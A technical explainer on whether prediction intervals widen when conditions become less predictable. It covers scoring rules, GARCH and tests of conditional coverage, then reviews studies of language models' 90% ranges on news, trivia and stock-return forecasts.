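# Do AI uncertainty ranges widen when the world becomes less predictable?

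## What it means for a range to respond to conditions

A forecast of a number is nearly always off by some amount, so forecasters often attach a range. They might say, for example, that inflation next quarter has a 90% probability of landing between 2% and 4%. Statisticians call such a range a prediction interval. Statistical software has produced prediction intervals for decades, and AI systems now produce many too. Large language models write them on request, and neural networks pretrained on large collections of data series give them for quantities such as electricity demand or river flow. AI weather models run a batch of forecasts in parallel, and the spread of the results gives the range.

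A 90% range can contain the outcome nine times in ten over a decade and still miss it half the time in a bad month. A range that widens when the outcome becomes harder to predict can still contain it 90% of the time. If the width stays about the same, the 90% is only an average over good and bad periods, and the range contains the outcome less often than that in the bad ones. Telling these two cases apart requires a few terms, three scores, and a test that is easy to run backwards.

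### Levels and coverage

A quantile is the value below which the outcome will fall with a given probability. If the 95% quantile for tomorrow's temperature is 24°C, the forecast gives a 5% chance of anything hotter. A 90% prediction interval normally runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, with a 5% chance of the outcome falling on either side. The 90% is the interval's nominal level. Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside their intervals.

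More than one pair of quantiles can bound a 90% range. The range from the 1% quantile to the 91% quantile has the same nominal level as the range from the 5% to the 95%, so a request for "a 90% range" doesn't specify which one is wanted. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) concludes that comparing intervals when the level is fixed but the quantiles are not is difficult and perhaps impossible. The scores below are meant for the central range, where the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the range.

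Marginal coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast ranges, averaged over all forecasts. Conditional coverage is that share within one set of conditions, such as volatile weeks. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that marginal coverage can be perfect while conditional coverage is very poor, because overconfidence in some regions can offset underconfidence in others. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most of the literature assumed errors of constant typical size even where that was clearly false, and then tested only whether overall coverage was correct. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) examined 80% intervals for daily bike rentals around Washington from three pretrained forecasting models. Overall coverage was close to 80% for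 all three, but over stretches of 100 consecutive forecasts it sometimes dropped below 60%.

### Calm days and turbulent days

An invented example shows how this happens. Forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on 80% of days and 3 on the other 20%, the turbulent days. Anyone can tell in the morning which kind of day it will be.

A forecaster who ignores the difference between calm and turbulent days can attach ±2.37 to every forecast. That interval covers about 98% of outcomes on a calm day, when it is more than two standard deviations, and 57% on a turbulent day, when it is 0.79 of a standard deviation. With 80% of days calm and 20% turbulent, it covers 90% of outcomes overall, which matches its stated level.

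A forecaster who checks the day's conditions can use ±1.645 on calm days and ±4.935 on turbulent ones, which is 1.645 standard deviations in each case. These intervals cover 90% of outcomes on both types of day. In this example, they are also slightly narrower on average than the fixed interval, with a full width of 4.61 against 4.74, because the fixed interval is wider than necessary on calm days, which are four out of five.

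Choosing whichever method reaches 90% coverage overall with the narrowest average interval gives the wrong result, because it favors intervals that are too narrow on turbulent days. Intervals of ±1.87 on calm days and ±3.42 on turbulent ones again reach 90% overall, with an average width of just 4.36, but their coverage on turbulent days is 75%. The average width is low because these intervals give up coverage on turbulent days, where each extra point of coverage requires the most added width.

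Judging intervals by coverage and average width alone can favor one that narrows when it should widen. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives an extreme example, using 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series whose variance depends on its own latest value. It compares three kinds of 95% interval, all with coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The interval that followed the true conditions had an average width of 4.00, and one that never changed averaged 5.45. The narrowest averaged 3.79, but it shrank to a single point whenever the variance was highest.

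### Three scores

A proper scoring rule avoids this problem by grading forecasts so that, on average, a forecaster scores best by reporting the probabilities she actually believes. Three such rules are common in work on forecast ranges. In the forms given here, lower scores are better.

Pinball loss grades a single quantile. Call the quantile level τ, the forecast q and the outcome y:

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

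loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For a 90% quantile, an outcome 10 units above the forecast q gives a loss of 9, and an outcome 10 units below it gives a loss of 1. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 0.1 per unit for every outcome below q and reduces it by 0.9 per unit for every outcome above q. The two effects balance when nine outcomes in ten lie below q, so the total loss is lowest when q is the 90% quantile.

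The interval score grades a lower bound l and an upper bound u together. Write the nominal level as 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome missed the interval)

The distance is zero when the outcome falls inside the interval. At the 90% level the multiplier is 20, so large misses raise the penalty sharply. Suppose a turbulent day brings an error of 4. The fixed interval's penalty is 4.74 for its width plus 20 × 1.63 for the miss, or about 37. The responsive interval contains the outcome, so its penalty is just its width, 9.87.

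The interval score is the sum of the two endpoints' pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) sets out. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) leaves out the multiplication, so its scores are one-twentieth as large at the 90% level. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. Raw interval scores from different papers can't be compared without checking the scaling and sign.

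The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a whole forecast distribution. Pick any threshold z. The forecast gives some probability, F(z), that the outcome will be z or less. Afterwards that was either true, which counts as 1, or false, which counts as 0. Subtract, square the difference, and add up over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

CRPS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels between 0 and 1. If the forecast is a single value, CRPS is the absolute error.

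Applied to the calm-and-turbulent world, the interval score puts the three intervals in the right order:

| Interval | Coverage, calm | Coverage, turbulent | Average width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ±2.37 | 98% | 57% | 4.74 | 7.8 |
| Skimping, ±1.87 and ±3.42 | 94% | 75% | 4.36 | 6.3 |
| Responsive, ±1.645 and ±4.935 | 90% | 90% | 4.61 | 5.8 |

Half of the fixed interval's score comes from the turbulent fifth of days, where it averages 19.4 against 4.9 on calm ones.

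CRPS is far less sensitive to whether a forecaster responds to conditions. A forecaster who ignores them and issues the same full distribution every day, the correct overall mixture of calm and turbulent days, gets a mean CRPS of about 0.83. A forecaster who issues the right normal distribution for each day gets 0.79. The gap is roughly 5%, whereas the fixed interval's mean interval score was a third worse. The gap is smaller because CRPS averages over all quantile levels, and the quantiles near the middle barely move when a distribution gets wider. A good CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a system's ranges widen when they should, yet much published forecast evaluation relies on CRPS.

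### Volatility, shocks and shifts

"Less predictable" covers several things, and a wider range helps with some more than with others.

The turbulent day in the example is a case of higher volatility. The series is centred where it was, but its typical movements are larger. Volatility tends to persist, so the sizes of recent errors help predict the size of the next one. A news shock is a single large move caused by an event such as a resignation, a default or an earthquake. A distribution shift is a change in the process that produces the data, such as inflation settling around 6% after years around 2%, and it makes past errors a bad guide to future ones.

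Hendry and Mizon (2014), in *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, similarly distinguish between ordinary random variation, rare extreme draws, and unanticipated shifts of the distribution itself. A forecaster can in principle calculate the probabilities of the first two beforehand, as with dice, although nobody knows when an extreme draw will come. No such calculation is available for an unanticipated shift.

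Hendry and Mizon also give a way to tell an extreme draw from a shift after the fact. Extreme draws from an unchanged distribution rarely occur in a row. Whatever the distribution's shape, the probability that two independent draws in a row are both at least ten standard deviations from the mean is below one in 10,000. After the mean shifts, outcomes cluster around the new mean, and each looks extreme relative to the old distribution. A run of misses on the same side therefore points to a shift. However, the first outcome after a shift looks just like a one-off extreme draw, so forecasters cannot tell which it is at the time.

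A range should widen soon after volatility rises and stays high. We can't reasonably expect it to widen before an unscheduled shock, so the fair test is how wide the next range is. Scheduled news is different because the date of an election or an interest-rate decision is public, so a range that spans it can be wider in advance. After a distribution shift, a wider range is a stopgap. It catches more outcomes for a while, but its centre is in the wrong place and has to move.

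### GARCH, a width that responds

Economists have had a standard recipe for a width that follows volatility since the 1980s. Its name is GARCH, for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, the last word meaning that the typical size of errors changes over time. As Engle, the economist who proposed its forerunner in 1982, describes the most widely used version, the best forecast of the next period's variance is a weighted average of the long-run variance, the variance predicted for the current period, and the new information that has just come in. That new information is the latest error, squared. In symbols, GARCH(1,1) is

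next variance = ω + a × (latest error)² + b × (current variance)

Here ω is a constant, a is the weight on the latest shock, and b is the persistence, which is the share of the current variance that carries over.

With ω = 0.05, a = 0.15 and b = 0.80, the long-run variance is 0.05 / (1 − 0.15 − 0.80) = 1. If the variance starts at 1 and the next error is 4, the variance rises to 0.05 + 0.15 × 16 + 0.80 × 1 = 3.25. The standard deviation therefore rises from 1 to about 1.8, and the 90% interval widens from ±1.645 to about ±2.97. An error of 1 would have left the interval unchanged, and an error of 0 would have narrowed it slightly. If later errors are of the size the model predicts, the extra variance shrinks by 5% a day, and about half of it is gone after two weeks.

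GARCH uses the squared error to update its range, so a larger error widens the range more. Cho and Matteson contrast it with quantile tracking, which changes the width by a step that depends only on whether the last interval missed, so a narrow miss and a large one have the same effect. Adaptive conformal inference, which corrects its intervals using a running record of hits and misses, is a related method. Cho and Matteson prove that just after a sufficiently large jump in volatility, GARCH gets closer to the correct width than quantile tracking does. The proof covers only the first step after the jump and assumes that the first error after it is about as large as the new volatility would suggest.

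GARCH still widens its ranges late. In the example world, if nobody can see a turbulent spell coming, the model's interval on the first morning is still ±1.645 and covers about 42% of outcomes that day. If errors of size 3 then arrive every day, its standard deviation rises to 1.5 after the first and 2.2 after the fifth, but it never exceeds 2.65 because the formula keeps pulling it back towards the long-run level. Putting more weight on the latest shock would speed this up, but it would also make the ranges swing after every chance outlier. Any method that learns from its errors will normally show some undercoverage at the start of a turbulent spell, so it would be unfair to fail an AI system for that alone.

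How much a range should respond to current conditions also depends on how far ahead it looks. Christoffersen and Diebold, in *How Relevant is Volatility Forecasting for Financial Risk Management?*, found that the forecastability of volatility decays quickly as the horizon lengthens. This week's turbulence can therefore inform a range for next week, but a range for a date a year away may be sound even if it hardly reacts.

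### Testing for a response

A researcher can test whether a system's ranges respond to conditions by grouping its forecasts according to something already known when the system issued them, such as volatility over the past month, the time of year, or the width of the interval itself. The researcher then compares average width and coverage across the groups.

If the intervals are wider in the rough group and coverage holds steady, the ranges respond as they should. If width stays the same and coverage falls, they do not respond. Ranges can also widen too little, which is easy to mistake for a proper response if one checks only width. The skimping interval from the example is nearly twice as wide on turbulent days as on calm ones (6.84 against 3.74), but its coverage falls from 94% to 75%. If neither width nor coverage changes, the sorting variable probably had little to do with predictability,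 and the test is inconclusive.

Scores need more careful interpretation than coverage. The responsive interval is exactly right on both calm and turbulent days, but its mean interval score is 4.1 on calm days and 12.4 on turbulent days because turbulent days are harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across different sets of situations mixes up how predictable the situations were with how good the forecasts were. Scores can therefore be used to compare two methods within the same group, but not one method across two groups. Average scores for small groups are also noisy, because scores are skewed and a few bad days dominate the average. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) scored a perfectly correct normal forecast against 100,000 random draws and found a skewness of 1.9 for CRPS, where a symmetric distribution has zero.

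Other tests use the order of the misses. Rolling coverage error measures how far coverage in a moving window strays from the nominal level. Christoffersen's approach treats hits and misses as a chain and checks whether a miss is more likely right after another miss. Clements and Taylor (2003) showed in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* that this chain test is inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it can within a trading day. They considered a regression-based test and a modified chain test.

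Days should not be sorted by the size of the forecast error to test whether ranges widen in rough conditions, because picking out large errors picks out misses. Suppose a year has only calm days, and ±1.645 is the right 90% interval on every one of them. The tenth of days with the largest errors will have 0% coverage and the rest will have 100%, with the same width throughout. The range will seem to have failed to widen when conditions got rough, even though conditions never changed.

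The responsive forecaster in the mixed world does little better under this treatment. Her coverage is 66% on the 10% of days with the largest errors. About a quarter of turbulent days happen to end in an error smaller than 1, and on those days her wide interval looks too cautious.

Sorting by extreme outcomes causes the same kind of problem and can make a bad forecast score better than an ideal one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a partly predictable quantity and compared an ideal forecast with an "extremist" one, which used the same information but added a large constant to every prediction. Over all cases, the ideal forecast had the better mean CRPS, 0.46 against 2.05. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, 0.79 against 0.96. Judging forecasters only after catastrophes therefore rewards those who always predict catastrophe,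 and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate. It recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted and then averaging the outcomes. Lerch and colleagues also find nothing wrong with sorting by the forecast. For those who care mainly about extremes, they recommend a version of CRPS that gives more weight to high thresholds but still counts every case. The ideal forecast again scores better on this version, 0.018 against 0.575.

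Dividing by the true answer can also make ranges seem to respond to difficulty when they don't. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) had language models give 90% ranges for quantities in the news, and plotted the width of the ranges against the error of their midpoints. They divided widths and errors by the true answer to put millions and percentages on one scale. The trend was upward for every model, which they took as a sign that the models adjust their widths to the difficulty of the question. The models may do this, but the plot can slope upwards even if they don't, because a smaller true answer increases both relative width and relative error. For example, a range of 50 to 150 has a relative width of 2 and a relative error of 1 if the true answer is 50, but 0.67 and 0.33 if it is 150. The benchmark also asks each model for a median forecast, and dividing by that instead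 would have kept the outcome out of the measure of width.

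## Language models giving 90% intervals on news questions

GARCH sets the width of its interval from its own recent errors. A language model asked how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter usually has no record of its recent errors, so it must estimate the width from the question and the text it was trained on or given. News questions therefore test whether a model can distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

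Qin and Andriushchenko built QuantSightBench, published in April 2026, from 1,000 questions with numerical answers. They generated the questions from news articles about events that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was about the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. About a quarter of the questions are about business, finance and technology, and nearly a fifth are about politics. All 11 models tested had a documented training cutoff before September 2025, to keep the answers out of their training data.

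The models answered questions in three settings. In the first they received only the question, and in the second they also received some background. In the third they could run unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. The background articles dated from January to August 2025, before any of the questions resolved.

### Coverage against a 90% target

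With the search tool, no model's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4%, GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, GLM-4.7 at 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance moves each figure by about three percentage points either way, which could change the order of the top three but is too little to explain the shortfall from 90%.

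Qin and Andriushchenko found that background information generally improved coverage and that searching improved it further, mostly for the open-weight models. Two of the proprietary models had lower coverage with the search tool. GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% with the tool and between 76.0% and 78.4% with background alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0% with the tool and between 69.9% and 72.7% without it. Reading more articles may have led these two models to narrow their ranges by more than their estimates improved.

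The figures without the tool vary because the researchers changed how much reasoning each model did before answering:

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

More reasoning helped Opus 4.5 by about seven points and the other models by little or nothing. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of models had larger calibration errors on prediction-market questions, because longer deliberation raised their confidence without adding evidence. That result concerns probabilities of events rather than ranges, so it doesn't contradict the Opus 4.5 result. Together, the two findings give little reason to expect that extra reasoning alone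 will close a gap of 15 points.

The wording of the request mattered about as much. Most people who ask a chatbot for a forecast don't specify a probability level. When asked for Montreal's population in 2027, for instance, GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million with no probability attached. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% from their prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. When they asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, the models gave wider ranges at higher levels, but the gap between the stated level and coverage also grew.

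### How far the misses fell outside

Coverage counts every miss equally, however far the answer falls outside the interval. To account for the size of a miss, the benchmark uses the interval score, but applies it to the logarithms of the bounds and the answer so that questions with answers in the billions don't dominate those with single-digit answers. The penalty for a miss then grows with the factor by which the nearest bound was wrong.

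GPT-5.4's mean score was 7.32. If its upper bounds were typically 2.7 times its lower bounds, the width of its ranges would account for 1 point of that score, using natural logarithms. The other 6.32 points would have to come from the quarter of questions where the answer fell outside the range. On those questions, the answer would typically be beyond the nearest bound by a factor of about 3.6, so the ranges would need to be much wider to include it.

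However, a few gross errors could produce the same average. A model that answers in millions when it should answer in single units is wrong by a factor of a million, which adds about 276 points to its score on that question. One such error in a hundred questions would add nearly 3 points to the mean score. These errors are most likely with very large numbers, where the models did worst. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several models' intervals contained less than half of these large answers. Most models' mean scores on them exceeded 10, and Gemini 3 Pro's reached 23.7.

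Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that a poor sense of scale is a main bottleneck. This fault is real but has little to do with whether ranges widen under uncertainty. A large number isn't necessarily harder to predict than a small one. For example, a city's population next year is easier to forecast than the number of goals in a match. Small counts are also easy to cover, because a range from 2 to 6 includes half of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. A range that is wrong by a factor of a thousand needs to be moved rather than widened.

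### Whether ranges widen on harder questions

The benchmark's direct evidence for widening is the plot of relative width against relative error, whose upward slope can come merely from dividing both by the true answer. A little algebra shows how strong that effect is. Take a model that gives the same range, with width W and midpoint m, to every question. If the true answer y is below the midpoint, then

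relative error = (m − y) / y = m/y − 1

relative width = W/y = (W/m) × (relative error + 1)

If a model gave the same range to every question, the points for answers below the midpoint would still lie exactly on a rising straight line. Answers above the midpoint would produce a falling line, but their relative error can never exceed 1, so they would occupy only the left edge of the plot. All the points further right would be overestimates, on the rising line. The 11 models certainly didn't give the same range to every question, so some of the slope may be genuine, but the plot can't show how much.

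The number of search rounds is better evidence because a model decides how often to search before it gives its range, so grouping questions by rounds doesn't sort them by outcome. Pooled across all models, coverage fell with each additional round, from about 86% after one to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched more on harder questions and that searching itself didn't cause the decline. Some questions needed hardly any forecasting. One asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035, and a model could answer that from a single good article because governments had already settled on $300 billion in November 2024.

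Weaker models searching more often could explain part of the decline in the pooled results of the 11 models, but not all of it. If each model's coverage were the same however often it searched, every group's coverage would be a weighted average of the models' overall figures, which run from 61.5% to 79.1%. No group could then reach 86%, so at least some models must have had higher coverage on the one-round questions than on the rest.

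If errors follow a normal distribution around the middle of the range, 86% coverage after one round means that the range extends 1.48 standard deviations each way, and 65% coverage after five rounds means 0.93. The ranges were therefore about 37% narrower relative to the size of the errors after five rounds than after one. How much the models widened their ranges depends on how much larger the errors became. If the errors were twice as large on five-round questions, the models widened their ranges by about 27% when they should have doubled them. If the errors were 1.6 times as large, the models didn't widen their ranges at all.

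The coverage figures fit either case, and in both the ranges widened too little. The figures would also fit if some of the extra misses came from ranges that were in the wrong place. The prompt encouraged widening, since it told the models to use wide intervals if they found no relevant articles. The "90%" label was nearly accurate when the model had searched once and far off when it had searched five times, so a reader who can see the search log can treat a high number of searches as a warning.

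This compares easy and hard questions from the same five months, though, rather than a calm period with a turbulent one. A model might give wide ranges for obscure quantities and still fail to widen its range for a familiar one, such as an oil price, after it becomes volatile.

### Why a 99% range covers 65%

Trivia-like estimation questions show more clearly how models set the width of their ranges, because the answers don't depend on the news. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small, cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for ranges at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. The questions were Fermi problems from a school science competition, which require a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³).

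The 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level also barely changed coverage. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. For a normal distribution, a 99% range is 57% wider than a 90% range, but any width GPT-4o-mini added caught almost no additional answers.

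Epstein and colleagues propose what they call a perception tunnel. In their account, the model has inferred a full distribution of possible answers, but on any one attempt it works with only a slice of it. The slice contains a share β of the total probability, at a random position, and the model treats it as if it were the whole. A range at level 1 − α then contains a share 1 − α of the slice, so

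actual coverage = β × (1 − α)

If β is 0.65, a 90% range covers 58.5% of outcomes, a 95% range covers 62% and a 99% range covers 64%. Coverage rises little and levels off at β, which roughly matches the data. The formula assumes that the full distribution is accurate. No experiment in the paper shows the tunnel directly, so it remains a hypothesis that fits the plateau.

If the hypothesis is right and each attempt covers a different slice of the distribution, asking the same question many times reveals the parts that any single answer leaves out. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds approach the ends of the correct 90% range as the number of attempts grows.

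The theory doesn't predict whether ranges widen for harder questions. If β were the same for every question, a model's ranges would be too narrow throughout, and coverage would be low but steady. The ranges would still widen whenever the model's inferred distribution did. The drop in coverage from 86% to 65% in QuantSightBench doesn't seem to fit this pattern. A smaller β on hard questions would produce such a drop, and the theory allows β to differ between questions, but it doesn't explain why β should shrink on hard ones.

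Epstein and colleagues also tried a correction based on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of ranges. They measured how far answers fell outside the ranges on one set of questions, then extended every new range by the same margin at both ends. Coverage rose close to each requested level, and at the 99% level the mean interval score fell by more than half for all three models they scored. But because the margin was uniform, the ranges did not become more responsive to a question's difficulty.

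### Reading the spread from inside the model

Another approach is to look for uncertainty in the model's computations instead of the range it states. Epstein and colleagues took a step in this direction by using the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different whole-number answers. They added up these probabilities, starting with the most likely answer, until the total reached the requested level. Coverage was 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, compared with 63%, 59% and 64% for the ranges the model stated. At the 90% level, though, the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the added width outweighed the gain in coverage.

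In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) estimated the spread of a model's answers from its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They gave Llama-2-7B short series of numbers and had it generate the next number 100 times to measure how widely its answers varied. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven quantiles of those answers from the activations alone, before the model had generated any digits.

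The probe worked well on the artificial series used to train it. Its estimates of spread closely tracked the spread of the model's answers, and its 90% ranges contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of those answers. This shows that Llama-2-7B's activations carry information about how much its answers will vary. The coverage figures don't measure how often the ranges contained the actual next value in the series, so they don't show whether the answers vary as much as they should. Piskorz and colleagues compared only single-number predictions with the actual next values.

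The probe also became overconfident on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues assembled about 45,000 real time series from 31 collections, such as daily births and airline passengers. When the probe had trained on series from all the collections, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers. That share fell to 82.1% when the test series came from collections missing from its training, and to 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

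Still, some evidence from event forecasting suggests that models have better information about uncertainty than they report. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that simple probes of open-weight models gave better-calibrated probabilities than the models stated, and that many forecasts were largely fixed before the model began to write out its reasoning. If the same holds for ranges on news questions, part of the shortfall in QuantSightBench is a failure to report uncertainty that the model already represents. Such probes need access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't run them on proprietary models.

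### Newer models

Models released since QuantSightBench appeared may have better coverage, since later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had better coverage on the benchmark than earlier ones from the same family. However, newer models were not always better calibrated in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested how well 15 models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions.

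The closest newer results are in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its system reads the news from 125 websites every day and writes questions about the following day, some of them numerical. The researchers scored the numerical forecasts with a relative weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at several levels. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6, whose intervals had covered 73.6% of answers on QuantSightBench, scored 1.11 in ReAct, a basic set-up that alternates reasoning and searching. In the same set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max scored about 0.91, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85.

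The newer models did better by 17% to 23%, at least on questions one day ahead. The software around the model also affected scores, sometimes far more. GPT-5.6 Sol's score ranged from 0.87 in the researchers' own set-up to 4.15 in another. A forecaster can lower this score by centring ranges better, without changing their widths, and an average over all questions doesn't show whether the hard ones received wider ranges. The low scores of Chen and colleagues' system therefore don't establish that its intervals are tighter or that they faithfully reflect the evidence, as the researchers infer.

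A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has been tested on a related task. *CausalDS* (2026) had models analyse data sets and give 95% intervals for the size of a cause's effect. GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the right answer 46% of the time. This figure is rough because each run contained at most a few dozen such tasks, but a shortfall of almost 50 points from the 95% target is too large to be due to chance. Across twelve models, 72% of the intervals that missed were centred in about the right place but were too narrow.

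The misses were also concentrated in the noisier versions of the data. The models gave wider intervals there, whether or not those intervals contained the answer, but they didn't widen them enough. That matches the skimping forecaster on turbulent days, and it is more specific than anything in QuantSightBench because the researchers controlled the noise. But the models were estimating an effect from a data set, so they had the relevant data and could calculate an interval with a standard formula, which they can't do when forecasting next month's news.

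### Near-parity with professional forecasters

These results seem hard to reconcile with how well AI now does in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly pits a team of its best AI bots against ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the summer round by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by an average of 20 points per question.

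A tie of this kind is weak evidence of whether 90% ranges contain 90% of outcomes. The score is relative, so two teams with equally overconfident ranges would also tie. Much of the score may come from questions that don't involve ranges. In the spring 2026 round, which ended almost as close, Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions, including 63 yes-or-no questions, 9 multiple-choice questions and only 21 with a continuous numerical answer. Skill on yes-or-no questions may not carry over to numerical ones. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on matched numerical ones at long horizons.

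In the spring round, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on the numerical questions but lost on the other two types. A year earlier, it had lost on the numerical questions by 23.2 points. Metaculus cautions against reading much into samples this small, but they offer no sign that bots are especially bad at expressing uncertainty about numbers.

One reason may be how the bots' forecasts are combined. For numerical questions, Metaculus averages the probability distributions of the bots on the team, and the average gets wider when they disagree. Suppose two bots each give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. If both centre it on 100, the combined distribution also has a standard deviation of 5. If one centres it on 100 and the other on 120, the combined standard deviation is 11.2, although neither bot is less confident.

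A team's range can therefore widen on a hard question even if no member widens its own, provided that hard questions produce more disagreement. An individual bot can use the same effect by combining several runs. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, does this before it submits a forecast, according to its maker. Epstein and colleagues recommend a similar method of repeated questioning. Disagreement can't widen the range in a single answer from a single model, which is what QuantSightBench scored and what most users see.

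## Stock and inflation forecasts: reacting to price swings and news

QuantSightBench compared easy and hard questions from the same few months. Financial markets allow a closer test, because a stock's past returns show how volatile it has been, and a language model can read those returns in its prompt. If the model uses them, it should give wider ranges for more volatile stocks.

### Ranges from ten years of stock returns

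Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test on GPT-4 in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* They picked 100 random months between 1926 and 2023, and 100 stocks of all sizes in each. For each of these 10,000 stock-months, they gave GPT-4 up to ten years of the stock's monthly returns without identifying the company. GPT-4 then gave its expected return for the next month, along with a low value it estimated the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high value it estimated the return had a 10% chance of exceeding. The low and high values form an 80% interval.

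These GPT-4 intervals averaged 23.4 percentage points wide. They contained the actual return 76.9% of the time according to the paper's text, and 76.5% according to its results table. A much simpler method, using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the returns in the prompt, did slightly better. Its intervals averaged 25.5 points wide and contained 79.0% of outcomes.

GPT-4's intervals did vary in width, though, and in much the same way as the historical ones:

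| Width in percentage points | Narrowest 5% below | Narrowest 25% below | Median | Widest 25% above | Widest 5% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 80% interval | 12.2 | 17.0 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 41.2 |
| Historical 10th to 90th percentile | 12.1 | 17.4 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 48.9 |

The two rows nearly match for quiet stocks and drift apart for volatile ones, where GPT-4's intervals were about a sixth narrower.

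Chen, Green and colleagues used a regression to estimate how far each of GPT-4's bounds moves when one feature of the past returns changes and the others stay the same. The features were the lowest return, the highest return, and the nine percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. When the historical 10th percentile was one point lower, GPT-4's lower bound was 0.81 points lower, and the other features hardly affected it. The upper bound moved by 0.49 points for each one-point change in the 80th percentile and by 0.32 for each one-point change in the 90th. Since the 80th percentile is closer to the middle, this made the upper bound too low. It averaged 11.9%, compared with 14.5% for the historical 90th percentile, and more returns landed above GPT-4's intervals (12.6%) than below them (10.3%).

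If a stock's past returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, the coefficients imply that GPT-4's interval widened by about 0.83 points for every extra point in the historical range. A stock twice as volatile as average would get an interval about 1.9 times as wide. It is reasonable for the interval to widen somewhat less than volatility does, since an unusually volatile stock tends to become less volatile afterwards.

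GPT-4 therefore gave wider ranges to more volatile stocks, but it is much less clear that its range for a given stock would widen when that stock became volatile. Percentiles don't depend on the order of the returns, so six turbulent months count the same whether they happened just now or nine years ago. Suppose a stock's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5% for nine and a half years and then 15% for six months. The correct 80% interval is now about ±19%, but the interval based on historical percentiles has widened only from ±6.4% to about ±6.8%. It would contain only 35% of outcomes while the turbulence lasts.

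GPT-4 may have given recent months extra weight, but the regression leaves limited variation for that to explain. The percentiles and extremes, together with an adjustment for each calendar month, explain 94% of the variation in the lower bound and 86% in the upper bound. The monthly adjustment could hide some of the extra weight, because a market-wide panic would make recent months turbulent for all the stocks in the sample.

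GPT-4 did react to the latest data in another task, where Chen, Green and colleagues had it rank ten stocks by their likely return the following week, using 12 weeks of past returns. It gave the latest week about 13 times as much weight as the week before. This was a mistake, because weekly returns tended to reverse. The paper doesn't include a regression with separate terms for recent and older volatility, which would show whether GPT-4's ranges had a similar bias towards recent months. It also doesn't compare coverage in calm and turbulent months.

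### Company executives did worse

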